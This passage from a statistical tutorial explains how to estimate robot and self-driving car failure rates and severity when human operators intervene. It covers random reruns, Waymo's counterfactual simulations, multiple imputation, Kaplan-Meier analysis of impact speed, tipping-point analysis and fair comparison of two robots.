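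Statisticians call this double sampling. Its main advantage over weighting by clutter or grip is that it doesn't depend on what the log contains. According to Yiannoutsos and colleagues, adjusting for measurements taken before patients dropped out can't account for the difference in survival between patients who dropped out and those who stayed. In robot testing, a careful rerun still includes factors that nobody recorded, such as a wet glass.

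The sample has to be random, though. The Kenyan outreach workers gave priority to patients who had recently started treatment, and they couldn't find everyone. *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis*, on a similar programme in Malawi, points out that choosing the sample in advance requires fewer assumptions and leaves only sampling error. Robot testers should choose the 20 stops at random before anyone looks at the videos. If they skip stops that look dangerous or tedious to set up, q will probably be too low. When they can't recreate a chosen stop, they should leave its result unknown instead of replacing it with an easier one.

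### What a rerun can't reproduce

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that real trials from the same starting position can end differently because of randomness and small changes in lighting or object placement. A dropped cup in a rerun therefore doesn't prove that the original trial would have failed. If the reruns recreate the situation well, they still give the right average over many stops, which is all q requires.

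Recreating the situation is harder than putting the objects back. When the operator pressed the button, the arm was moving, and the glass may have been sliding in the grip. A rerun that starts from rest leaves out both motions and may make the arm look safer than it is. Many control programs also use recent camera images or movements they have already planned, so a program restarted without this data may choose a different path.

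Testers can avoid these problems by repeating the whole trial from the beginning, but then they estimate how often such trials fail, rather than whether the stopped trial would have failed. Suppose that from one starting position the arm swings wide in one run out of five, and that every wide swing breaks a glass. The operator stopped the original trial because of a wide swing, so it would certainly have failed. Reruns from the beginning would fail only 20% of the time, because the arm would not swing wide in most of them.

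A compromise is to start a few seconds before the operator pressed the button, replay the recorded movements up to that moment, and then let the control program take over. The arm then has the right speed, and the program has received roughly the right images. It also helps to rerun some trials that the operator didn't stop, from a similar point. If half of those trials originally failed but only a quarter of their reruns do, the reruns don't reproduce something important, and q is probably too low.

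### How Waymo simulated what its drivers prevented

Nobody can return real traffic to its earlier positions, so the self-driving car company Waymo used simulation instead. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 miles driven with nobody in that seat, up to September 2020.

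The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In another 27 cases, the operator took over and there was no contact, but the simulation ended in one. The paper counts two of the real contacts as simulated because they would have been somewhat worse without the operator, so it lists the total of 47 as 18 actual and 29 simulated events.

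Counting only real contacts would therefore have missed more than half of the total, but counting every takeover as a failure would have overstated it by far more. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety. More than 99.9% led to no contact in simulation, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers.

For each takeover, Waymo first simulated its own car from its position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, using the same software version that had been driving. A newer version would have been misleading, because engineers had improved it using these events. Waymo then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user.

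An overlap in the simulation doesn't necessarily mean the car would have crashed. In one hypothetical example in the paper, the car slows down for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator realizes this, takes over and drives on at the old speed. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing, and the car behind runs into it because it still moves at full speed, as it did in the recording. In reality, its driver would probably have braked.

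Whenever Waymo found an overlap, it therefore ran a second simulation with a model of how people react. The model includes a response time and limits on how hard someone can brake or swerve, and Waymo fitted it to real collisions and near-collisions. To keep the results simple, Waymo had the model give one fixed reaction to each situation, although real drivers vary.

Some results depended heavily on what Waymo assumed about the other person. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed the other driver was too drunk, ill or tired to try to avoid the collision. If it had assumed an alert driver, the simulation might have ended without contact.

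The method is also biased toward finding too few contacts, because the second simulation can remove a contact that the first one found but can't add one that the first one missed. For example, if the operator brakes and the driver alongside then moves away, the recording shows an empty lane, although that driver might have stayed there if the Waymo car had continued. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some events simulated as harmless might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest that giving each takeover a probability of contact, instead of a yes or no, could improve the method.

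### Checking simulated outcomes

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company tested its simulator's assumptions on closed courses, and that neither simulation nor driving was enough by itself to show the cars were ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a later model of human response times, based on drivers who had their eyes on the road. Waymo used that model as a standard for its cars to meet, so it doesn't show whether the 27 simulated contacts would have happened.

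No road test could show that, because each situation happens only once. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, avoided this problem by running the whole test in a simulator, where they could replay the same traffic with a different action. They tested world models, neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see next.

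In one example, a red car came out of a side street. Zhang and colleagues asked what the camera would have recorded if their own car had accelerated. The replay showed that the red car would still have appeared, but it was missing from the video the model generated. The model had received only the video from before the change, when nothing indicated that the red car was coming. With both models they tested, the researchers recovered many such events by also feeding in what the camera recorded afterwards.

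The same applies to stopped robot trials. A simulation that uses only data recorded before the stop will leave out a visitor who walks up to the table two seconds later. Waymo's method, by contrast, uses the recorded movements of others after the takeover. Zhang and colleagues also assume that other road users don't react to the changed action, which is reasonable for about a second, roughly the time a driver needs to respond. After that, the problem of the following car returns.

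For robot arms, simulated success rates can closely track real ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six robot control programs in 90 matched sessions each. A world model generated a video of each session from the first camera image and the program's movements, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the robot succeeded. Across the six programs, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

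The model may still misjudge a single stop, because errors in individual sessions can cancel out across 90 sessions. It also received the program's movements as input, and after a stop there are no more of them. The program would have to choose further movements from the generated video, and small errors in the images could then lead it further and further off course.

### Correcting simulations and expert judgements with real reruns

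Badithela and colleagues have a way to use a simulator without trusting it. They run many trials in simulation and a few of the same ones on a real robot, and use the difference to correct the simulated average:

corrected rate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) for the trials with both

Suppose testers simulate all 38 stopped glass trials and 16 fail, or 42.1%. Of the 20 trials that were also rerun on the real robot, 9 failed in simulation (45%) and 6 failed in the real reruns (30%), so the simulator overestimates the failure rate by 15 percentage points. Subtracting 15 points from 42.1% gives a corrected q of 27.1% and a robot-alone failure rate of 22.3%. This is slightly lower than the 23.4% from the reruns alone because the simulated failure rate was lower for the 18 trials that nobody reran than for the other 20.

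The correction removes the simulator's average bias even if the simulator is poor, as long as the real reruns are a random sample. But a poor simulator doesn't make the estimate more precise. Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm picking up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. When the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25%. At a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was more than 20%. In a third test, the correlation was about zero and simulation didn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

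They got these correlations partly by averaging many simulated runs from slightly different starting positions, and they still call it extremely challenging to predict the real result from one particular position. Simulation would add little to the glass trials, which have only 18 stops left to simulate, but it could be much more useful to a company with thousands of logged stops.

The same formula works for human predictions. An expert can watch all 38 videos and predict how each trial would have ended, and the testers can use the 20 reruns to correct the expert's average. In Seegert and colleagues' study of a self-driving van, an expert classified all 30 takeovers but had no reruns to check the classifications against. Operators can also write down their own prediction right after each stop, which takes a few seconds.

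*Q-OIL* gives some reason to doubt these predictions. It found that the human's movement was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, judged by how much each movement was worth to an ideal controller. This measures how well people steer, not how well they predict failures, but it suggests that people often step in without improving on what the robot was doing.

### Filling in the remaining results several times

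After the 20 reruns, 18 of the stopped trials still have no result. Multiple imputation fills in the missing results with random draws several times and uses the differences between the completed data sets to measure how much uncertainty the missing results add.

For the glass trials, each data set keeps the 20 rerun results and draws the other 18. The analyst first draws a value of q, because 6 failures in 20 reruns don't show that q is exactly 30%. Each of the 18 trials then fails with that probability. Five rounds might look like this:

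| Data set | Drawn value of q | Failures among the 18 | Total failures in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 34% | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 27% | 5 | 23 |
| 4 | 41% | 8 | 26 |
| 5 | 30% | 5 | 23 |

Each total includes the 12 broken glasses and 6 dropped cups. The average failure rate is 23.4%.

Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, give the uncertainty. W is the average of the squared standard errors within the data sets, B is the variance between their estimates, and m is the number of data sets:

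total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B = 17.9 + 1.2 × 3.3 = 21.9

The variance is 21.9 squared percentage points, so the standard error is √21.9 = 4.7 points. If the analyst had filled in the 18 results once and treated them as fact, the standard error would have been about √17.9 = 4.2 points. The 95% interval, from about 14% to 33%, is wider than the interval from the reruns because it also allows for chance variation in the numbers of broken glasses and stops.

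Skipping the first draw and using 30% every time would make the data sets too similar. The number of failures among the 18 would have a standard deviation of about 1.9, compared with about 2.6 when q also varies. Five data sets are also few, so another five could give a noticeably different B. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* (Leacy, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used 25.

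Their study estimated how common HIV was among 34,446 adults in Zambia. Almost a third had no test result, mostly because they refused the test. People who already knew they were infected may have been more likely to refuse. Among men who said they had tested positive before, 42% refused, compared with 29% of those who said they had tested negative. About 97% of the people who reported an earlier positive result and took the test were positive again, so these reports were very informative.

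Leacy and colleagues therefore included people's own statements in the model that filled in the missing results. In robot testing, the equivalent is the operator's prediction at each stop. If the arm drops the cup in most of the reruns where the operator expected a failure and in few of the others, the analyst can draw the remaining 18 results using one value of q for stops where the operator expected a failure and another for the rest.

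### Shifting the filled-in results

Leacy and colleagues also tried different assumptions about the missing results by multiplying the odds of infection among people without a test result by up to 5. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Statisticians call this delta adjustment because they add a number, delta, to the logarithm of the odds.

The next table does the same for the glass trials. In the middle column, the testers have no reruns and start from the 12 failures among the 62 trials that kept running. In the last column, they have the 20 reruns and shift only the other 18 results.

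| Odds of failure multiplied by | Failure rate without reruns | Failure rate with 20 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 30.3% |

The failure rate doubles from the top row to the bottom one without reruns, but rises by less than half with them. A buyer who accepts a failure rate of up to 35% could take the arm in either case, but one with a limit of 25% would need to know which row is right.

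The analyst should have a reason for the range of multipliers. Leacy and colleagues based theirs on expert opinion and a study in Malawi that had followed people through repeated rounds of testing. Robot testers could use reruns from an earlier test with the same operator. If they picked the 20 stops to rerun at random, there is little reason to expect the other 18 to differ much, so a multiplier of 5 would be extreme. A multiplier of 5 would be more reasonable if they had left the most dangerous-looking stops for last and run out of time.

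### Why supervised data can mislead the imputation model

Testers with thousands of trials might train a model to predict failure from the state of the arm, then use it to estimate how the stopped trials would have ended. If the training data come from supervised trials, the model can learn to classify the most dangerous states as safe, as Dyagilev and Saria found with hospital software.

They demonstrated the problem with an invented disease. Half of the simulated patients developed a worsening fever and the other half a rising white blood cell count, and either could be fatal. Treatment returned a patient to a harmless state. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 patients to predict deaths and tested it on another 1,000. A score of 1 means the model ranked every patient who died above every patient who survived, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

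| Treatment in the training data | Treatment in the test data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 |
| Severe fever, 10% chance per time step | The same | 0.978 |
| Severe fever, 30% chance per time step | None | 0.769 |
| Severe fever, 30% chance per time step | High cell count only, 30% chance per time step | 0.510 |

The third row, in which treatment ends after training, is the closest to removing the operator. The second row shows why testers might not notice the problem. The model's predictions look excellent as long as treatment stays the same, and so would those of a robot model tested on more supervised trials.

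In these simulations, treated patients who survived counted as survivors, which is like counting stops as successes. Leaving the stopped trials out of the training data avoids that mistake but can cause a similar one. Suppose the glass slips in 20 trials and the operator stops 17 of them. In the other 3, the slip is so slight that the operator lets the arm continue, and the glass arrives safely. A model trained only on trials the operator didn't stop would learn that slipping glasses don't break, and would predict success for all 17 stopped trials.

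Dyagilev and Saria trained their model on comparisons instead of outcomes. An expert looks at two moments and says which patient is sicker, and the model learns a score that ranks them the same way. In the simulations, a simple rule supplied the comparisons, and the scores stayed at 0.97 or above under every pattern of treatment. Engineers could likewise compare two video frames and say which glass is closer to falling. The operator's later decision to press the button doesn't change how dangerous the scene looked.

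A ranking doesn't give a failure rate, though. It could place the glass in one stopped trial in more danger than the glass in another, even if both would have reached the tray. To turn the scores into probabilities, testers would still have to rerun some of the stopped trials, preferably a few from each part of the ranking.

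## Estimating how severe failures would have been without the stop

So far, a broken glass has counted as one failure, however hard it hit. That is enough to calculate a failure rate, but not to decide whether people can safely stand near the arm. When an operator stops the arm too late to prevent a failure, the failure still counts, but the arm is already slowing down when the glass hits, so the recorded harm is lower than it would have been without the stop.

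Suppose the arm is carrying the glass towards a metal post at 2 m/s. The operator presses stop when the glass is half a metre away, and the brakes slow the arm at 3 m/s². With u as the speed when braking starts, a as the deceleration and d as the distance, the speed at impact is:

v = √(u² − 2ad) = √(2² − 2 × 3 × 0.5) = 1 m/s

Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the impact had a quarter of the energy it would have had at 2 m/s. The arm needed 67 cm to stop, so if the brakes had come on 17 cm earlier, the glass would have survived and the trial would have counted among the 38 stops instead of the 12 failures.

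Testers can often identify a late stop from the speed and distance alone. Avoiding the post required a deceleration of u²/2d, where u is the robot's speed and d its distance from the post. That came to 4 m/s², and the brakes could deliver only 3 m/s². Traffic researchers make the same comparison in the Crash Potential Index, one of the measures reviewed in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023).

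They also have a measure of how hard a collision will be after braking. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives it as:

conflict severity = Δv − time to accident × deceleration × m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

Δv is the change in speed that the collision would cause without braking, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the braking vehicle and the other vehicle. A fixed post acts like an infinitely heavy vehicle, so the last factor is 1. At constant speed the arm would reach the post in 0.25 seconds, which gives 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.25 m/s. This is higher than the true 1 m/s because braking lengthens the approach to 0.33 seconds, so the brakes act for longer.

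### Severity as a censored quantity

If the log records only an impact at 1 m/s and that the operator had braked, the tester knows that the unbraked impact would have been at least that hard, but not how much harder. The severity is therefore right-censored, like the time to failure in a stopped trial.

Insurers have similar data. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, explains that when a loss exceeds a policy's limit, the insurer may record only the limit. Similarly, a force sensor that can't read above 100 newtons records any harder impact as 100 newtons. In both cases the limit is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on the size of the loss or impact.

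Survival analysis can handle such data because it can use measurements other than time. Any measurement that only increases will do, according to *Application of survival analysis to model proliferation likelihood of Escherichia coli biofilm*, which applies the method to bacteria heated by a laser. In *Female and Combined Male–Female Injury Risk Functions for the Anterior Pelvis*, Hanggi, Kong and colleagues (2025) used force, pressing seat-belt webbing against 20 pelvic bones from female donors to find out how much would break them. They identified the breaking force in 14 tests. In four, the belt tore first, and in two the bone didn't break, so they treated those six forces as right-censored.

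The 14 known breaking forces average 4,240 newtons, but the curve fitted to all 20 tests implies an average of about 5,700. Leaving out the censored tests would have made the bones look weaker than they are. Censoring seems reasonable here, because the force at which a belt tears presumably has little to do with the strength of the bone behind it.

### A Kaplan-Meier curve for impact speed

In the running example, suppose a breakage is severe if the glass hits something at more than 1.5 m/s. Of the 12 failures, 3 were severe and 9 were minor. In 4 of the minor failures, the operator had braked before the impact. Two of those 4 glasses hit at 0.4 m/s and the other two at 1 m/s.

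The Kaplan-Meier calculation works as before, with speed in place of time. A failure is "at risk" at a given speed if the glass is known to have hit at that speed or faster. Braked impacts leave the at-risk group at their recorded speed without counting as events.

| Impact speed | At risk at the start | Unbraked impacts | Braked impacts | Share that would hit harder | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
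| Up to 0.5 m/s | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 m/s | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 to 1.5 m/s | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Over 1.5 m/s | 3 | 3 | 0 | | |

An estimated 42% of the 12 failures, or about 5, would have been severe without braking. The log records 3 severe failures, or 25%. Excluding the braked impacts would give 3 of 8, or 37.5%.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that a braked impact at 0.4 m/s would otherwise have been as hard as a typical failure above 0.4 m/s. This is doubtful if operators brake hardest in the worst cases. Drivers seem to do so. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* found that drivers who took over from an assistance system braked harder when they were closing in faster on the car ahead (rank correlation 0.61) and when they had less time before a collision (−0.50). If operators do too, their braking turns what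 would have been the worst impacts into mild ones. The estimate then assumes these impacts would have been typical without braking, so it is too low.

A stop button usually brakes equally hard each time, but the censoring is still not independent. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Chen, Bang and Hoch, 2024) describes a similar problem with medical costs. Healthier patients build up costs more slowly, so their costs are lower when they leave a study and would also have been lower in the end. A patient who leaves with low costs is therefore not typical, even if the reason for leaving had nothing to do with health. Similarly, with the same braking, a slow arm hits more gently than a fast one, and would also have done so without the brakes. This can make the Kaplan-Meier estimate of severity too high.

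The braking distance can settle the question in the example:

- If the brakes acted over the last 50 cm in all four cases, the glasses would otherwise have hit at about 1.8 and 2 m/s. All four failures would have been severe, making 7 of 12.
- If the brakes acted over only the last 10 cm, the glasses would have hit at about 0.9 and 1.3 m/s. All four would still have been minor, leaving 3 of 12.

If the log records the arm's speed and distance at each stop, the Kaplan-Meier curve is mostly unnecessary. Calculating severity from these values still assumes that the arm would have kept its speed, although it might have slowed down or sped up on its own.

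### From 3 to 45 severe failures

The 38 trials that the operator stopped in time could also have ended in severe failures. Without any assumption about them or about the braked impacts, the bounds for 100 trials are:

| Result in the log | Trials | Fewest severe without stops | Most severe without stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failure | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Minor failure after braking | 4 | 0 | 4 |
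| Minor failure without braking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped with the glass intact | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Delivered | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All trials | 100 | 3 | 45 |

The severe-failure rate without stops is therefore between 3% and 45%, a 15-fold range. The range for failures of any kind, 12% to 50%, is only about fourfold, so the log is even less informative about severe failures than about failures overall.

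Reruns can narrow the range of 3% to 45% if the testers measure how hard the plastic cup lands. Suppose that 3 of the 6 cups dropped in the 20 random reruns hit at more than 1.5 m/s. Each rerun represents 1.9 stopped trials, so about 5.7 of the 38 would have ended in severe failures. Adding the 3 recorded severe failures and up to 4 braked ones gives a severe failure rate of 8.7% to 12.7%. Allowing for chance in the reruns widens this to about 5% to 21%.

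### When the stop causes the harm

A stop can also cause harm, which the reasoning above does not account for. Some emergency stops cut power to the whole robot, and a gripper that holds its load by suction or an electromagnet may then drop it. If the arm is holding a glass high above the floor, the stop could break the glass even if it was in no danger before.

In such a case, the failure would have been less severe without the stop, or wouldn't have happened. The recorded severity is then an upper bound, so it is left-censored. If the stop itself caused one of the 3 severe failures, the lower bound falls from 3% to 2%. Testers can check whether stopping makes the robot drop the cup by pressing stop during a few ordinary trials with a plastic one.

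Sudden braking can also endanger others. Schwall and colleagues describe a collision, simulated by Waymo, in which the self-driving car slowed almost to a standstill during a left turn. The driver behind was going too fast and following too closely to react in time, and hit it at an estimated 16 miles per hour. The self-driving software braked in that case, but an operator who halts a mobile robot in a busy corridor could cause the same kind of accident.

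### How a good operator can hide both frequency and severity

A skilled operator prevents many failures and makes some of the others less severe, so the robot appears to fail less often and less severely. The discerning and nervous operators described earlier supervised different arms but had identical logs. Suppose both logs also show 3 severe failures and 4 minor ones after braking.

| | Discerning operator's arm | Nervous operator's arm |
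|---|---|---|
| Failures in the log | 12 | 12 |
| Severe failures in the log | 3 | 3 |
| Severe failures softened by braking | 4 | 0 |
| Severe failures prevented by timely stops | 10 | 0 |
| Severe failures without the operator | 17 | 3 |
| All failures without the operator | 30 | 14 |

Without an operator, the first arm would fail about twice as often as the second and have almost six times as many severe failures. Reporting severity wouldn't reveal this difference, because the operator has affected the severity figures too.

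Waymo's data from Arizona show how much severe harm a supervised record can miss. The right-hand column again includes the two real contacts that the operator made less severe.

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts without the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Injury possible, at least one airbag | 3 | 5 |

An injury was possible in 4 of the 18 actual contacts (22%) and 13 of the 29 simulated ones (45%). With so few contacts, this difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if operators are best at preventing serious collisions. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag happened only in simulation. One of those five was the most severe of all 47 contacts, in which another car turned left across the Waymo car's path.

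### What measurements after a takeover add

A single measurement at the moment of the stop can miss the most dangerous part of an event. The driving study used 20-second recordings centred on the moment an assistance system switched off. The full data set has 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers. The study's main measure of danger is the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed.

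In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the one ahead, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. In 40% of the 323 cases that reviewers classed as rapid closing, the time to collision later fell below two seconds.

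The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because braking takes time to build up, and even effective braking may not raise the time to collision at first. With closing speed c and distance s, the time to collision rises only when the deceleration relative to the car ahead exceeds c²/s. For the arm approaching the post, that is 8 m/s², twice the 4 m/s² needed to avoid the impact. A falling time to collision after a stop therefore doesn't prove that the stop came too late. Testers also need to know how close the robot came and how fast it was still moving.

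Any estimate of what would have happened without the takeover still has to start from measurements taken at that moment, because everything recorded later includes the effect of the driver's braking. According to the study, its data can't show how these situations would have developed with the assistance system still on.

The recorded time of a takeover can be slightly late. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. The typical gap was 0.08 seconds, but an arm moving at 2 m/s covers 16 cm in that time, almost the 17 cm that separated the late stop from a timely one. A robot log should therefore record the operator's button press and the start of braking as separate times.

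### What to record at the stop and afterwards

For the arm that hit the post, the log could contain:

| Measurement | When the operator presses stop | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 m/s | 1 m/s at impact |
| Distance | 50 cm from the post | 0 cm, or the closest approach if the arm misses |
| Time to contact | 0.25 s at constant speed | 0.33 s until the actual impact |
| Contact force | None yet | Highest force during the impact, such as 90 N |

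Time to contact can't replace speed in estimating severity. An arm moving at 2 m/s, 50 cm from a post, and the same arm moving at 0.1 m/s, 2.5 cm away, both have 0.25 seconds left, but the slower one would hit with 1/400 of the energy. Force matters most when the arm is already pressing against something, since its speed is then close to zero however much damage it is doing.

The measurements also need to be frequent. The driving study recorded some signals up to 100 times a second, which would give about 33 readings between the button press and the impact. Its video, at 20 frames a second, would have only six or seven frames from that interval.

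If the arm could hit a person, testers also need to know how likely each speed or force is to cause an injury. Dancerel-Bourlon, Delille and colleagues estimated such risks for people shot while wearing body armour in *Experimental and numerical replication of blunt ballistic impact* (2025). They recreated real cases on an artificial torso and in simulation, then used survival analysis to relate the measurements to the injuries. A common test standard allows the armour to be pushed in by up to 44 mm. They estimated that this depth carries a 45% risk of a broken rib and a 52% risk of a lung injury. These figures are rough because they come from fewer than 20 cases, but they are a reason not to call an impact minor just because it is below an official limit.

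## Reporting the result and comparing two robots

Each method so far gives a different failure rate for the same 100 glass trials. Whoever reports the test has to choose a main figure, but can also give readers enough information to recalculate it:

| Item | Glass trials |
|---|---|
| Result in the log | 12 broken glasses, 38 stops, 50 deliveries |
| When the stops happened | 18 after pick-up, 16 after carrying, 4 after setting down |
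| Rate to be estimated | Robot-alone failure rate |
| Main estimate | 23.4%, from 20 random reruns (95% interval about 14% to 33%) |
| Bounds without assumptions about q | 12% to 50%, or 7.0% to 59.6% allowing for chance |

The first two rows matter most because readers can calculate the bounds from them even if they reject the main estimate. ICH similarly asks drug companies to report how many intercurrent events of each kind happened in each treatment group, and when.

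The reruns are a good basis for the main estimate because they show how some of the stopped trials might have ended. Testers without reruns could use the Kaplan-Meier estimate or leave out the stopped trials. If nobody can defend what the main estimate assumes about those trials, it is better to report only the bounds.

The report should also show how the failure rate depends on q:

| Stopped trials that would have failed | q | Robot-alone failure rate | Source of this value |
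|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 38 | 0% | 12% | Counting stops as successes |
| About 4 | 11% | 16.2% | Kaplan-Meier estimate |
| About 7 | 19% | 19.4% | Dropping the stops |
| About 11 | 30% | 23.4% | Random reruns |
| 13 | 34% | 25% | Tipping point for a 25% limit |
| About 15 | 40% | 27.4% | Weighting by clutter |
| 19 | 50% | 31% | Half of the stops prevented a failure |
| 38 | 100% | 50% | Counting stops as failures |

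### Finding the tipping point

Suppose a buyer requires a failure rate below 25%. The arm passes if 0.12 + 0.38q is less than 0.25, so q must be below 0.13/0.38, or about 34%. Statisticians call this threshold, where the conclusion changes, the tipping point. The arm therefore passes only if at most 12 of the 38 stopped trials would have failed.

The testers now only have to argue that q is below 34%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. But a stricter buyer might want the whole 95% interval to be below 25%. With 100 trials, that allows at most 16 failures in total. Only 4 of the 38 stopped trials could then be failures, which lowers the tipping point to about 11%.

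*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing a tipping point with a familiar value to judge how extreme it is. The arm failed in 19.4% of the glass trials that nobody stopped. The stopped trials would have to fail about 1.8 times as often to reach 34%. This comparison doesn't reassure the buyer, because an operator who presses the button when the glass heads for the table edge could easily pick out trials that risky.

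The reruns don't settle the question either. The arm dropped 6 cups in 20 reruns, which gives a 95% interval for q of 14.5% to 51.9%. The whole interval would be below 34% if the arm had dropped 2 cups or fewer, and above 34% if it had dropped 12 or more. With 3 to 11 drops, the testers need more reruns or have to say they don't know whether the arm passes.

People can also agree on a tipping point but disagree about what it means. Oodally and colleagues reanalysed CodeBreaK 200, a trial in which the lung cancer drug sotorasib significantly delayed death or worsening of the disease compared with an older drug. About 13% of the patients assigned to the older drug never received it, compared with 1.2% of those assigned to sotorasib, and most of them soon withdrew from the trial. The result stops being significant if the early dropouts in the older-drug group had a hazard 55% lower than that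 of the patients who stayed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found the same tipping point and concluded that the result wasn't robust. The company called the FDA's assumptions too optimistic about the dropouts. Oodally and colleagues see some merit in both views. The tipping point requires the dropouts to have done better than the patients on sotorasib, which seems unlikely because the dropouts had few other treatments. But the assumption shifts the group's survival curve only modestly, which suggests that the result is fragile.

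A second trial, of the breast cancer drug neratinib, was easier to judge. The drug would lose its significant advantage only if patients who left the neratinib group early had about three times the hazard of the placebo group, which Oodally and colleagues call highly improbable.

They also recommend setting rules for the range of assumptions before seeing the results. For the glass trials, the testers could write down beforehand that they consider any q from 10% to 60% plausible, and why. They could not then conclude that the arm meets the 25% limit, because the tipping point is inside that range.

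### When the ranking depends on the stops

Suppose the testers compare the arm from the running example, robot A, with robot B. In 100 trials, B breaks 20 glasses and delivers 75, and the operator stops it in the other 5.

| Treatment of stops | Robot A | Robot B | Lower failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 12% | 20% | A |
| Dropped | 19.4% | 21.1% | A |
| q = 24% for both | 21.2% | 21.2% | Neither |
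| q = 50% for both | 31% | 22.5% | B |
| Failures | 50% | 25% | B |

If both robots have the same q, A is better when q is below 24% and B is better when it is above. But there is no particular reason for q to be the same. Oodally and colleagues suggest varying the assumptions for both groups at once when people leave them for different reasons. For the robots, this gives a simple result:

- If at most 7 of A's 38 stopped trials would have failed, A is better whatever B's stopped trials would have done.
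- If 14 or more would have failed, B is better.
- If the number is between 8 and 13, the ranking depends on B's 5 stops.

The testers should therefore spend most of their effort on A's stops.

### Why operators may treat the robots differently

An operator's trust in a robot affects both how often they stop it and how many of those stops are necessary. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people cleared a table together with a robot arm. Some inexperienced participants stopped the arm from moving a wine glass because they were afraid it would drop the glass. The arm could handle every object, so q was zero for those stops.

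People also intervened significantly less often when the robot built up trust by moving plastic bottles first than when it went straight for the objects that earned the most points. Chen and colleagues also programmed a strategy for a robot that was likely to drop the glass. The robot deliberately failed with the bottles first, so that people would trust it less and take the glass themselves. Those interventions would have a high q.

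Suppose robot A moves jerkily and the operator stops it at every wobble, so only 10% of its stopped trials would have failed (q = 10%). Robot B moves smoothly, and the operator stops it only when the glass is already slipping, so its q is 80%. The failure rates are then 15.8% for A and 24% for B, but an analyst who assumed a q of 50% for both would wrongly choose B.

The operators may also differ. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, where all 27 participants watched identical recorded runs, novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience. If novices supervised A and experienced staff supervised B, the logs could differ even if the robots were identical.

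### How a test can be precise and wrong

Suppose the testers run 1,000 trials with each robot and get the same proportions as before. An analyst who counts stops as failures finds that B's failure rate is 25 percentage points lower than A's, with a 95% interval of 21 to 29 points. Another analyst counts stops as successes and finds that A's failure rate is 8 points lower than B's, with an interval of 5 to 11. Both results are highly significant, but they can't both be right about which robot would fail less often on its own.

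As with a single robot, these intervals allow only for chance. If we assume nothing about the stops, A's failure rate could be anywhere from 13 points lower than B's to 30 points higher. Allowing for chance as well widens this range to between 24 points lower and 43 points higher with 100 trials per robot, and to between 16 points lower and 34 points higher with 1,000.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents N-SCORE, a method for comparing two robot control programs. Testers can check the evidence as trials come in instead of completing a fixed number, and they can use scores for partial progress. But a better statistical test doesn't correct the scores of stopped trials, so if those are wrong, testers could reach the wrong ranking after fewer trials.

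### Designing a fairer comparison

Testers can make the comparison fairer by hiding which robot is running and randomizing the order of the trials. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), Ankile and colleagues ran every control program from the same starting position, in random order, before the operator set up the next one. Changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention therefore affected all the programs about equally. They also gave the programs new anonymous labels at each position and revealed which was which only after the session.

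These precautions matter because small changes in the setup can have large effects. In PhAIL, the model GR00T completed 57.8% of its task when the external camera and the destination bin were on the same side of the workspace, but 35.6% when they were on opposite sides. A comparison that used one arrangement mostly for A and the other mostly for B could easily produce the wrong winner.

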